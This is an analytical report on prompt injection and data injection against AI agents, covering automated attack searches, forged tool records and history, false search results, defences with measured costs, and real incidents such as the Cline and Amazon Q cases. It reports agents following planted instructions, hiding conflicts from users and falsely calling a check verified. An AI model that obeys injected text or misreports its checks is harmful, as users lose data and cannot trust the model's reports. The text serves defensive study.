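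Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting something basic about how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. The people who beat Claude Opus 4.5 may also have been the best attackers, whose attacks would succeed more often against any model. Either way, a developer who tests a robust model with attacks collected from weak ones will get a reassuring but nearly meaningless result. An attacker with access to a robust model can practise on it and then use what works against agents that run on cheaper models.

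Some attacks also needed very little adaptation to new tasks. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks, all telling the model it was inside a simulation. Together, the attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### Automated attacks

A competition is expensive to repeat for every new model, so researchers also use programs to search for attacks. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared two search methods on 80 pairs from AgentDojo, each combining a user task with an attacker goal. Both methods come from research on jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its rules.

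The first, GCG, needs access to the model's weights. It places 15 meaningless tokens before the attacker's command and 15 after it, then changes them over 800 steps to maximize P(*y* | *c*, *a*), where *c* is the rest of the context, *a* is the attacker's text, and *y* is a reply that agrees to carry out the command. It chooses which tokens to replace using the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would alter that probability.

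The second, TAP, only needs to send text to the agent and see how it responds. One language model writes several versions of the attack. The agent reads each version, and another model scores the response from 1 to 10 for how fully the agent complied. TAP keeps the highest-scoring versions, and the first model revises them in the next round.

| Target | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 24.1% | 45.2% |
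| GPT-5 | under 1% (using attacks written for open models) | 4.7% |

TAP did better although it knew less about the target. Gradients were nearly useless here. When Hofer and colleagues replaced tokens at random in two of the four settings, the attack worked at least as well as with gradients. Keeping a model's weights secret may therefore not protect it much if an attacker can query it.

The success of the TAP attacks depended heavily on which model wrote them. GPT-5 wrote the TAP attacks in the table, and each had to work across many different tasks. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, the success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5. Attacks of this kind will probably improve as models do, even without a better search method. A more accurate scoring model could also make the method stronger, because only about half of the attacks rated as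 successful on Qwen3-4B actually were.

Different attacks also worked on the two targets. Qwen3-4B often followed text that claimed authority and ordered it to drop its task. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders, and the attacks that succeeded on it fitted the user's task. For example, one presented the attacker's account as the payment details on a bill the user had asked the agent to read. Another described deleting a file as a step the agent had to complete before it could create the user's calendar event. This supports the view that harm is harder to notice when it is close to the task. It also suggests that as models learn to reject obvious commands, the remaining attacks will look more and more like ordinary data.

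GPT-5 often stopped to ask the user for more details, which defeated the attack. An agent running with nobody to answer its questions would lose that protection.

After a failed attack, AdapTools uses a language model to work out from the target's reasoning why it refused, and to revise the attack, for up to five rounds. It stores the approaches that work and merges similar ones into a smaller library for new tasks. To pick the harmful tool, it estimates from past sessions which tool the agent would normally call next, and looks for a dangerous tool with a similar description. This last step assumes that the attacker controls a server the agent is using and can see the agent's latest call, so someone who only sends an email couldn't use it.

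When the models had no defence, AdapTools succeeded 26.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 35.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 12.0% and 22.4% for the best earlier method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt that method themselves because its code wasn't public, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The attacks also reduced the share of users' tasks that GPT-4.1 completed, from 66.0% to 44.8%.

A third approach trains a model to attack by rewarding it when it succeeds. This is difficult against the strongest targets. According to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), two earlier attackers of this type never found a single working attack on frontier models, so they had no reward to learn from. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) trains the attacker and the defending model against each other. The attacker may only change text that an outsider could plausibly control, such as one tool response. (Attacks aimed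 at a particular defence are more successful, and a later section deals with them.)

### What repeated attempts add up to

The earlier example of a hundred emails is one case of a general formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, this gives a 4.9% chance of at least one success over 10 attempts and 63% over 200. At the highest rate, 8.5%, the chance is 59% over 10 attempts.

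It is doubtful that the attempts are independent, mainly because the success rate varies between tasks. Suppose attacks succeeded 5% of the time on one task in ten and never on the other nine, for an average of 0.5%. An attacker making 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed on the vulnerable task, but the chance of success averaged over all ten tasks would be about 10% instead of 63%. The competition results suggest something in between, since nobody found a working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios.

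Published tests with repeated attempts fit this explanation. Schneier on Security quotes rates for GPT-5.6 Sol after one attempt and after 15. VentureBeat reports similar figures for up to 200 attempts on a model without safeguards, from the system card that Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. Hofer and colleagues tried each pair of tasks 24 times, using four separately optimised attacks.

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
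|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5, with TAP | 4.7% | 24 | 69% | 30% |
| Anthropic's model | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

In all three tests, the formula overestimates the chance of a success. But the observed chance is still several times the rate for a single attempt, so a developer who sees only that rate will underestimate a persistent attacker.

The formula can also give too low a result, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try. Varying the attacks also helps, and *AutoPI* (2026) describes a search method that looks for attacks that differ from one another. An attack that fails once may also work when repeated. In the competition, attacks that had worked once often failed when the researchers reran them on the same model, so the same attack can have different results on different tries.

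This matters little to an attacker who doesn't care which victim they reach. If they send one email to each of 10,000 people and 0.5% of the attacks work, the expected number of successes is 50, whether or not the attempts are independent. The actual rate would probably be lower than in the competition, because the attacker can't see the conversations.

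## False data in tool results that the agent believes

Some attacks give the agent false information instead of a command. Suppose a user asks an office assistant to post the sales forecast to a web address that the user's manager has emailed. A stranger has also sent an email, and part of its body is formatted to look like a separate email from the manager, with a web address the stranger controls. If the assistant mistakes that part for a real email from the manager, it sends the forecast to the stranger while still carrying out the user's task.

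Most defences against prompt injection check for commands in what should be only data, or for an agent that has left the user's task. False data contains no commands, and an agent misled by it is still working on the user's task.

### Trusted and untrusted data

Choi and colleagues named the attack "agent data injection" in July 2026. They divide the context into an instruction *I*, which is the system prompt and the user's request, and agent data *D*, which is everything the agent retrieves or generates while it works. The data has two parts, *D* = (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ):

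- **Trusted data**, *D*ₜ, is what the tool or the agent's software generates by its own logic, such as an email's sender field, a file's identifier or the name of the tool that ran.
- **Untrusted data**, *D*ᵤ, comes from outside with little or no change, such as the body of an email or a product review.

"Trusted" here means that an outsider can't write to it, which is no guarantee that it is correct.

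The attacker embeds some text *D*ₐ in the untrusted data, which the researchers write as *D*ᵤ ∥ *D*ₐ. In instruction injection, the kind of attack described in the previous section, the model responds almost as if that text had been part of the instruction:

LLM(*I*, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ ∥ *D*ₐ)) ≈ LLM(*I* ∥ *D*ₐ, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ))

In agent data injection, it responds almost as if the text had been part of the trusted data:

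LLM(*I*, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ ∥ *D*ₐ)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*D*ₜ ∥ *D*ₐ, *D*ᵤ))

The left-hand sides are identical because the attacker writes in the same place both times, but the right-hand sides differ because the model mistakes the text for something different each time. A defence that only stops the model from treating *D*ₐ as part of *I* does not stop it from treating *D*ₐ as part of *D*ₜ.

### Why a forged boundary works

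Tools usually return results in a structured format such as JSON, which uses quotation marks, colons and braces to separate fields and records. Ordinary software reads this format with a parser, which follows exact rules. If the body of an email contains a quotation mark, the mail tool puts a backslash before it so that the parser treats it as part of the body. If a stranger writes a fake email inside the body of a real one, the parser therefore reads it as body text.

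A language model judges from the surrounding text where one record probably ends and the next begins, rather than applying those rules, so a passage that looks enough like a new record can pass for one. The forgery can succeed even with punctuation that a parser would reject as a separator. On GPT-5.2, forgeries succeeded 41.8% of the time with backslashed quotation marks, 43.3% with curly quotation marks, and 38.8% with dollar signs in place of quotation marks.

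Whether the fake record was complete mattered more. Attacks with a complete record succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 11.8–20.0% when the attacker added only stray fields that didn't form a valid record.

The separators inside a tool result are ordinary characters that anyone can put in an email, unlike the special tokens described earlier that mark a speaker's role, which an outsider cannot type.

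### Three demonstrations

Choi and colleagues tried the attack on real products, and forged a different kind of trusted data each time.

The first target was the identifier of an element on a web page. The software behind a web agent typically gives the model a summary of the page that numbers every button, link and passage, and keeps its own list matching numbers to elements. On a test shopping site, the researchers posted a product review containing a fake entry for a "Read More" button, with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. They asked the agent to summarise the reviews. The model tried to click "Read More" to see the rest of a review, but the software looked up the number and clicked "Buy Now". The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. All three number elements in order, so an attacker can work out the right number in advance.

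The second demonstration turned a sensible precaution against the user. Anyone can comment on a public project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so a developer might tell a coding agent to apply only a fix suggested by a maintainer, one of the people who run the project. The researchers posted a comment whose body contained what looked like a second comment, from a maintainer, recommending a command. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all took the maintainer to be the author and went ahead with the attacker's command. By default they ask the user first, but Claude Code's request described the command as the maintainer's suggestion, which passed the false fact on to the user. (Approval requests in general belong to a later section.)

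In the third, the researchers forged part of the agent's own history. They submitted a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, and asked the agent to review it and merge it if it looked good. An agent normally reads the description and then fetches the code. This description contained a fake record of the fetch, with a tool call and a result that showed a harmless change. The same three coding agents concluded that they had already seen the code and moved to merge the pull request, which contained a malicious script.

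Forging tool history gives an attacker the most freedom, because they can invent any step, including a security check. It also takes the most preparation, because the AI company's servers format the record of tool calls out of public view, and the attacker has to get the model to reveal the format. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that his team got GPT, Claude and Gemini to reveal theirs, with varying effort. He said a company's smaller models are easier to break and tend to share the format of its larger ones.

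The researchers sent ChatGPT and Claude emails with a fake email inside. When the user asked who had sent the message, both assistants named the forged sender. According to The Hacker News, there was no public report in July of anyone using agent data injection outside research. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack was valid, but Choi had not heard of any fix.

An agent is less likely to believe a forged history when a real one contradicts it. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) studies coding agents that summarise their own history to save space, which can make it unclear who said what. The attacker plants a fake approval from the user, hoping that the summary will record it as real. This worked about half the time when the history didn't include the agent's own audit of the code it was to run. When the history included an audit that ended in a refusal, the attack worked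 once in 50 tries, even with a fabricated tool result that showed a successful check. In the pull-request demonstration, the fake inspection replaced the agent's own, so the agent had no real result to compare it with.

### How often models misread the data

Choi and colleagues measured the weakness outside any particular product, using 157 test cases built from calendars, emails, shared files, GitHub discussions, paper reviews and web pages. The model had to answer a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment, and an attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's data.

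All six models were vulnerable. On JSON data, attack success rates ranged from 31.3% for Gemini 3 Pro to 43.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. On web pages, they ranged from 33.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Unlike mail tools, web agents don't mark or alter punctuation in page text, so the attacker could use the real separators. This probably explains much of the difference.

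The web figures are less precise than they look. They differ in steps of 6.7 percentage points, which suggests that each model faced only 15 web attacks, compared with about 67 for JSON. None of the six models is now its developer's newest. A wrong answer about who wrote a comment also does no harm until an agent acts on it.

### Defences built for commands

To test agents that take actions, the researchers added 108 data injections to the AgentDojo benchmark and ran them on GPT-5.2, along with 935 of the benchmark's existing instruction injections. Whatever the defence, at most 0.7% of the instruction injections succeeded, compared with up to 50.0% of the data injections.

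That contrast is somewhat unfair to the defences. The instruction injections have the benchmark's fixed wording, and only 0.2% of them succeeded with no added defence at all, so there was almost nothing left for a defence to stop. The data injections were new. But the high rates for data injection stand whatever one makes of the comparison, and the way each defence failed fits the explanation that it was checking for something else:

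- Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter that scans incoming text for injected commands, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections.
- AlignmentCheck uses a model to judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred 14 to a human, giving the forged data as its reason in only one of them. The actions did fit the request, so there was little for it to object to.
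- IsolateGPT has the agent plan its steps before it reads any outside data. The plan survived, but false data still supplied the details, and 40.7% of attacks succeeded.

Three other defences did better, at very different costs:

| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by written policies | 22.2% | 81.4% |
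| CaMeL in strict mode, which tracks where each value came from | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the assistant finished barely a third of its ordinary tasks, which makes it hard to sell. A later section covers data-flow tracking, the method CaMeL uses. Progent works only as well as its policies, which someone has to write for each set of tools.

Removing punctuation from untrusted text also made attacks less successful, but it led to fewer correct answers. In the tests on models alone, it cut the attack success rate to 3.0% or less on JSON and to between 0% and 26.7% on web pages. The filter has to strip nearly all punctuation because so many characters can serve as fake separators, and this destroys web addresses and file paths. Without an attack, the share of correct answers fell from 81–85% to 68–72% on JSON and from at least 97.8% to 67–81% on web pages.

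### Why unpredictable identifiers helped

The "Buy Now" attack failed on one browser agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Atlas identifies each page element by a random string instead of a number, and generates the string when the agent reads the page. An attacker has to write the review before the string exists, so the fake button can't carry the real button's identifier.

Choi and colleagues tested this idea on all six models. With random identifiers on web pages, no attack succeeded when the attacker made no guess or guessed wrong. When the researchers supplied the correct identifier, the success rate returned to 60–100%. The models were still about as easy to fool, so the protection depended entirely on the attacker not knowing the identifier.

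The result on JSON was different. The researchers added six random characters to each field name and told the model to trust only fields with those characters. Attacks succeeded at most 3.0% of the time even when the attacker knew the characters, so secrecy can't fully explain why the defense worked. Perhaps the extra instruction made the models read the structure more carefully.

Random tags need a format with named fields or labelled elements, which plain prose lacks. They also failed against attacks that added an extra entry to a list. For example, an agent asked to total a user's bank transactions included a fake one, even though its field names had the wrong tag. Such attacks account for most of the 28.7% of attacks that got through.

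### Falsehoods with no forged structure

An attacker can mislead an agent without forging a boundary if the agent accepts false claims published openly. A web page can contain a wrong price or an invented refund policy, and a search tool that works correctly will return it. In the notation above, the text stays in *D*ᵤ, and the model may well identify it as web page content but still make the mistake of treating it as true.

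*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), an earlier paper by Kim, Choi and Lee, used "data injection" in a wider sense that covers this case. In its example, a user asks an agent to install some software, and the agent searches for a guide and finds a malicious one. The agent runs the attacker's script because it is trying to do what the user asked.

How readily do agents accept such claims? In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test system called Potemkin that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. They asked five agents to judge 150 claims taken from a fact-checking dataset, and replaced one, three or five of every ten search results with false ones. Their measure, the drift rate, is the share of wrong verdicts among the cases in which the agent gave a verdict:

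DR = P(*r* ≠ *y* | *r* ≠ ⊥)

Here *r* is the agent's verdict, *y* is the truth, and ⊥ means that the agent declined to judge.

With genuine search results, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong. One false result in ten raised this to 40.2%, three to 55.8% and five to 57.9%, so an attacker gains little by adding more false results after the first few. Those agents ran on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o. With half the results false, five models from 2025 and 2026 did better on average, with drift rates between 26.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 52.4% (DeepSeek-V3.2).

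False results were most convincing in the neutral tone of a news agency, with a drift rate of 54.8%, compared with 42.4% for a formal style full of citations and 36.9% for gossip. The researchers suspect that training has made models less likely to believe text that is obviously meant to persuade. They also report that agents rejected true claims more often when the wording was cautious (14.5%) than when it was confident (6.8%), but this difference seems to be based on only about ten errors against five and may not replicate.

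False data can also waste an agent's time without convincing it of anything. In a second test, Zhan and colleagues added invented papers to a database of real research and had them cite one another in a circle. The 2025 and 2026 models followed these citations in 51–99% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model most resistant to false claims, followed them in 58%, so doing well on one test doesn't mean a model will do well on the other.

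### Agents that know the right answer

An agent can reach a wrong verdict from false search results without judging badly. People give agents search tools because a model's own knowledge is incomplete and out of date, and an agent with no other information has little choice but to use what it finds. False results are more worrying when they lead an agent to abandon a correct answer it already had.

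In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that did arithmetic. They replaced the relevant part of each tool's result with a plausible error, then measured two rates. The adoption rate is how often the error reached the agent's final answer. The override rate counts only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries.

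| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic program | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving altered search results. Even when the search results contained an absurd substitution, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents repeated it 12.6% of the time. In a smaller version of the search test, stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, had override rates of 33.3–40.0%.

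Many agents seem to have noticed that something was wrong. They often called the tool again when its results were false, and some questioned the result in their reasoning or even stated the correct value there. But they still gave the user the false answer and rarely mentioned the conflict, like the agents that identified a poisoned tool description and then obeyed it.

Using a more capable model may not solve this problem. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer errors, though not with every tool. However, *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports that among agents that could consult a specialised classifier, stronger models followed it more completely, even when they had better alternatives of their own. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that an agent that keeps receiving misleading results can do worse than one that gets no results.

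### What calibrated trust would take

Calibrated trust means weighting a tool's result by how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model working alone answers some kind of question correctly 90% of the time, a tool does so 99% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree and one of them is right, it is the tool about 92% of the time, so the agent should defer to it. If an attacker corrupts the tool so that it is right only half the time, the tool is right in just 10% of such disagreements, and an agent that still defers will usually be wrong. A single result may contain no clue that the tool has changed, so the agent needs information from another source.

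One source of such information is provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and whether anyone has checked it. Labeling data with its provenance seems to help only a little. Yang and colleagues found that marking search results as low-reliability reduced their adoption in every model tested, but only partly. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) describes a small study of Claude Opus 5 in which a false code for an item was planted in a tool result. The model gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when the record also carried a note that it was unchecked, along with other details about its origin. When the planted code was correct, the note made the model more hesitant, and its right answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12.

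A label also gives no protection if the attacker can write it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) proposes checking any claim that the agent has completed a safety step against a log that only the software running the tools can write. This should defeat the forged code review, because the log would contain no call that fetched the code.

Checking against a second source can protect an agent better than a label. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool for checking the code. The model used it in all 144 conversations and never gave a false answer, including in the 96 where the planted code was wrong. This is close to a best case, since the prompt invited the model to check and the checking tool was always right. But in the study by Yang and colleagues, prompts that told agents to verify results also reduced adoption of false results with all three tools, with little loss of accuracy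 when the results were correct. The loss was larger when Zhan and colleagues told agents to scrutinise everything their tools returned. The success rate of false claims fell from 41% to 14%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83% to 54%.

Checking a tool result against a second source helps only if the attacker can't change that source. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), the attacker used false warnings to try to make agents abandon legitimate tasks. Forged labels on the warnings made little difference because the agents checked the warnings against an official record, and the three models abandoned 0%, 7% and 20% of tasks. When the attacker could change the official record, the models abandoned 93–100% of tasks. Stopping was then the correct response to the record, so more care by the agents would not have helped.

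A source used to check a fact also has to cover that fact. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that didn't test whether a person could have been in the recorded places at the recorded times. The model still reported that the timestamps were verified and fully consistent.

The most dependable check may be one made outside the agent. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), a post on the security company Akamai's blog, describes an invented AI travel agent called Varda, which has a rule against booking without a successful payment. A customer types a fake payment result into the chat, along with a fake reply in which Varda accepts it. Varda finds the fake result in its history and books the flight. The flights server receives a payment number in the right form and issues the ticket. The scenario is an illustration, not a test of a real system,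 and Akamai sells a product that it says detects such attacks. But Amit's recommended fix depends on neither that product nor Varda's judgement: the flights server should look up the payment number in the payments database before issuing a ticket.

Such a check works when the receiving system has its own record of the relevant fact. A shop's server couldn't have caught the unwanted purchase in the first demonstration this way, because the order was valid and came from the customer's own browser.

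## What file deletion and write access add to the damage

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works, but not how much harm it does. The same email could lead the office assistant to give its user a misleading summary or to delete a year's worth of the user's files, depending on which tools the assistant has and whose authority it uses.

### Harm depends on the tools

Suppose the assistant starts with only read tools and its developer adds one ability at a time. The table shows what a single successful attack could do after each addition.

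| Ability | Possible harm | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the inbox and files | The summary omits a message or contains a falsehood | Yes, if the user notices before acting on it |
| Sending data out | A stranger receives the sales forecast | No |
| Changing records | A supplier's bank details become the attacker's | Usually, unless somebody has already paid |
| Deleting permanently | The folder of forecasts is gone | Only from a backup |
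| Running code | Any of the above, plus software that keeps running after the session | Sometimes, by rebuilding the machine and replacing its passwords |

Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, ranks web agents similarly in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (2026). Sewani considers an agent low-risk if it can only summarise pages, and a high-impact target if it can send email, run commands or make payments.

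These abilities overlap more than the table shows. A tool that reads web pages can also send data out, because it sends the address of each page to another computer, and an attacker can get the model to put private text into that address.

Running code adds the most damage, because a program can normally use any file or password available to the user's account. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes malicious "skills" (add-ons for agents) that led agents to run a program that steals credentials. The program was set up to search more than 100 places, across several operating systems, for keys to cloud services, databases and code repositories. An agent with a command line can often reach many of these places, even if its developer only meant it to run tests.

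### Theft needs three conditions, destruction only two

Data theft needs all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" introduced earlier: private data to steal, untrusted content through which the attacker can reach the model, and a way to send the data out to the attacker. A developer can therefore prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of them.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, in which researchers had found flaws that let attackers steal data. The companies fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data could leave. Users who connect tools from several publishers don't get this protection, because no single company controls the combination.

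An attack that deletes or changes data needs only untrusted content and a tool that can make the change, so blocking the ways to send data out doesn't prevent it. If the developer removes the assistant's posting tool and every other outbound channel, a malicious email can no longer get the assistant to send the sales forecast to a stranger. It can still get the assistant to delete the file, because the attacker doesn't need to read it or receive anything back.

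An assistant can therefore pass Willison's test, which he designed for data theft, and still be dangerous. One of his examples does include deletion. An email contains instructions for an assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox, and the deletion would help to hide the theft.

Fewer attackers may be interested in destruction alone than in stealing data. They can sell stolen data or use it to break into accounts, while deleting a stranger's files is mostly useful for sabotage. But destruction requires less of the agent than theft does, so it may tempt someone who only wants to cause trouble.

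### What makes a tool call costly

Two calls to the same tool can do very different amounts of damage, partly because one may be easier to reverse than the other. Deleting a file does little harm if last night's backup is on another machine, but the file may be lost for good if its only backup was in the same folder. Leaked information can't be taken back, although a leaked password is no longer useful once the user changes it.

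An agent's credentials, the passwords and access tokens that prove what it is allowed to do, determine how much a single call can affect. If the agent's token covers only one folder, a mistaken call can at worst delete that folder, but if a developer reuses an administrator's token, the same call could delete files across the whole company.

**Speed** leaves less time to intervene. In one case described below, a script an agent wrote reportedly deleted about 540 files a second. A user who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost more than 5,000.

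The hardest damage to foresee is the **effect on other systems**. Merging a change to a project's code may start automatic jobs that test, package and publish it. A changed bank account number may have no effect until the payments system runs on Friday, and restoring the original number on Monday won't recover the money already sent.

### Expected loss

A simple formula combines how often attacks succeed with how much they cost:

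*L* = *n* × *p* × *d*

Here *L* is the expected loss, *n* is the number of attempts, *p* is the attack success rate and *d* is the average damage per success.

Suppose the office assistant receives 200 emails a year telling it to delete a folder of sales forecasts, and each has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the lowest success rate in the public competition described earlier. The damage figures here are invented. Restoring the folder after a recoverable delete takes an employee an hour and costs $50, while recreating it after a permanent delete costs the company $20,000.

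| | Recoverable delete | Permanent delete |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 200 |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Damage per success | $50 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $50 | $20,000 |

The assistant is equally easy to fool in both cases. To reduce the loss from permanent deletion to $50 by improving the model alone, the developer would have to lower the attack success rate to 0.00125%, or one attack in 80,000. Changing what the delete tool does achieves the same reduction without improving the model.

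The example is too simple in two ways. First, an attacker can permanently delete a folder only once. If nobody recreates the folder during the year, the expected loss is about $12,700, based on the 63% chance calculated earlier that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds.

Second, a recoverable delete usually has a deadline. If the bin empties after 30 days and there is a 5% chance that nobody notices by then, the average damage per success is 0.95 × $50 + 0.05 × $20,000, or about $1,050. Nearly all of that comes from the few deletions that nobody notices in time. Recoverable deletion therefore protects much less against an attacker who can also get the agent to hide what it did, as many participants in the competition managed to do. (A later section covers how to make deletion recoverable.)

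Expected loss is also an average, and a company that couldn't survive losing its customer database shouldn't take much comfort from a low one.

### Cases outside the benchmarks

Public reports of prompt injection often group together researchers' demonstrations on their own accounts, attempts by real attackers, and attacks that affected someone.

| Case | Entry point | Tool used | Authority behind it | Confirmed harm |
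|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server, May 2025 (demonstration) | A post on a public project | Tools for reading private code and proposing changes | The user's GitHub account | None, because the researchers used demo accounts |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 (attempt) | Malicious code in an official release | A command-line agent | The developer's computer and cloud accounts | None, according to Amazon |
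| Cline, January–February 2026 (completed) | Probably the title of a post on a public project | A command line | An automated job, then a stolen publishing token | Unrequested software on users' machines |
| Ten web pages, April 2026 (attempts at most) | Text on the pages | Whatever the visiting agent has | The agent's user | None reported |
| AGENTS.md file, October 2026 (attempt) | A file in a Downloads folder | A coding agent's ability to install software | The user's account | None reported, because security software stopped the installation |

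### The GitHub demonstration

Developers store projects on GitHub in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can usually post an "issue" on a public repository to report a bug or make a request. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which the researchers set up a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones, then put a malicious issue in the public one.

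They asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the malicious issue, fetched information from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request on the public repository. The information included the invented user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

All the tools worked as designed, and the agent used only access that the user had given it. Willison cites this case as an example of a single MCP server that meets all three of his conditions. The data got out through a write tool, since opening a pull request changes the project's public page. The user could close the request, but anyone who had already read it would still know the salary.

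Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose to always allow them. The researchers showed a single attack and gave no success rate. Invariant Labs also sells tools for preventing such attacks, which is a reason to be cautious about its claims of how widespread the danger is, though it doesn't undermine the demonstration.

### Two attempts on developers' machines

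Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers can add to the editor Visual Studio Code. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, an access token in the project's build settings had wider permissions than it should have. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's repository, and AWS unknowingly included the code in version 1.84.0.

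JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the added code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent and prompt it to wipe the computer and the user's cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the targets included local files, cloud storage, running servers and user accounts. A syntax error stopped the code from running, and AWS found no changes to any customer's systems.

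The agent would have received the malicious prompt as its main request, without having to mistake a stranger's text for the user's, so this wasn't indirect prompt injection in the sense used here. It is still a clear example of an attacker who wanted destruction and didn't need any data back. We can't tell whether the agent would have obeyed, because the attack failed before the prompt reached it.

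SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the extension had been installed more than 964,000 times. This is the total since the extension first appeared, so it doesn't measure how many people received the malicious version.

The AGENTS.md case was also an attempt. Developers put a file with this name in a project folder to instruct coding agents, which treat it as legitimate guidance. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a malicious one in a customer's Downloads folder. It contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a harmful software package. Forever's software blocked the installation.

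The file's origin is unknown, but TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* says the researchers assume a browser saved it to the Downloads folder from a compromised website, since a website can put a file there without asking the user. Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there.

In Forever's laboratory tests, Codex carried out the attack more than 90% of the time, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware. It also added the attacker's server to its own settings. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that later sessions in other folders also loaded the server. Deleting the file would therefore not have undone the attack.

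The researchers also wrote their own file, which sent Claude Code's traffic to a server they controlled and exposed the user's login token. Claude Code followed this file about half the time. This attack was a demonstration and wasn't in the customer's file. Forever sells software that monitors agents, and the news reports of its tests don't give the number of attempts behind either percentage.

### How an issue title reached Cline's users

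The Cline case affected other people's machines and shows that an agent with limited permissions can still cause widespread damage. In December 2025 the maintainers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, set up Claude to sort new issues on their GitHub project. *Post-mortem*, Cline's official account (Saoud Rizwan, 2026), explains that any GitHub user could open an issue and that Claude could run commands while analysing it. The software also placed the issue's title directly in Claude's prompt.

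The agent's GitHub permissions looked fairly safe because it could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code. However, the job it ran in shared a cache (files stored to speed up later work) with the job that published Cline's nightly versions. Anyone who got Claude to run a malicious command could plant files in the cache. The publishing job would later load them and run the attacker's code, which could steal the tokens for releasing new versions of Cline.

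In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan, who discovered the flaw, describes testing the first step on a copy of the project. Claude ran his command in every attempt. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, received no reply to several messages, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable job within 30 minutes. It then tried to cancel the exposed tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the public library that distributes Cline's command-line program.

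On 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish an altered version of that program. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without asking the user, and was available for about eight hours.

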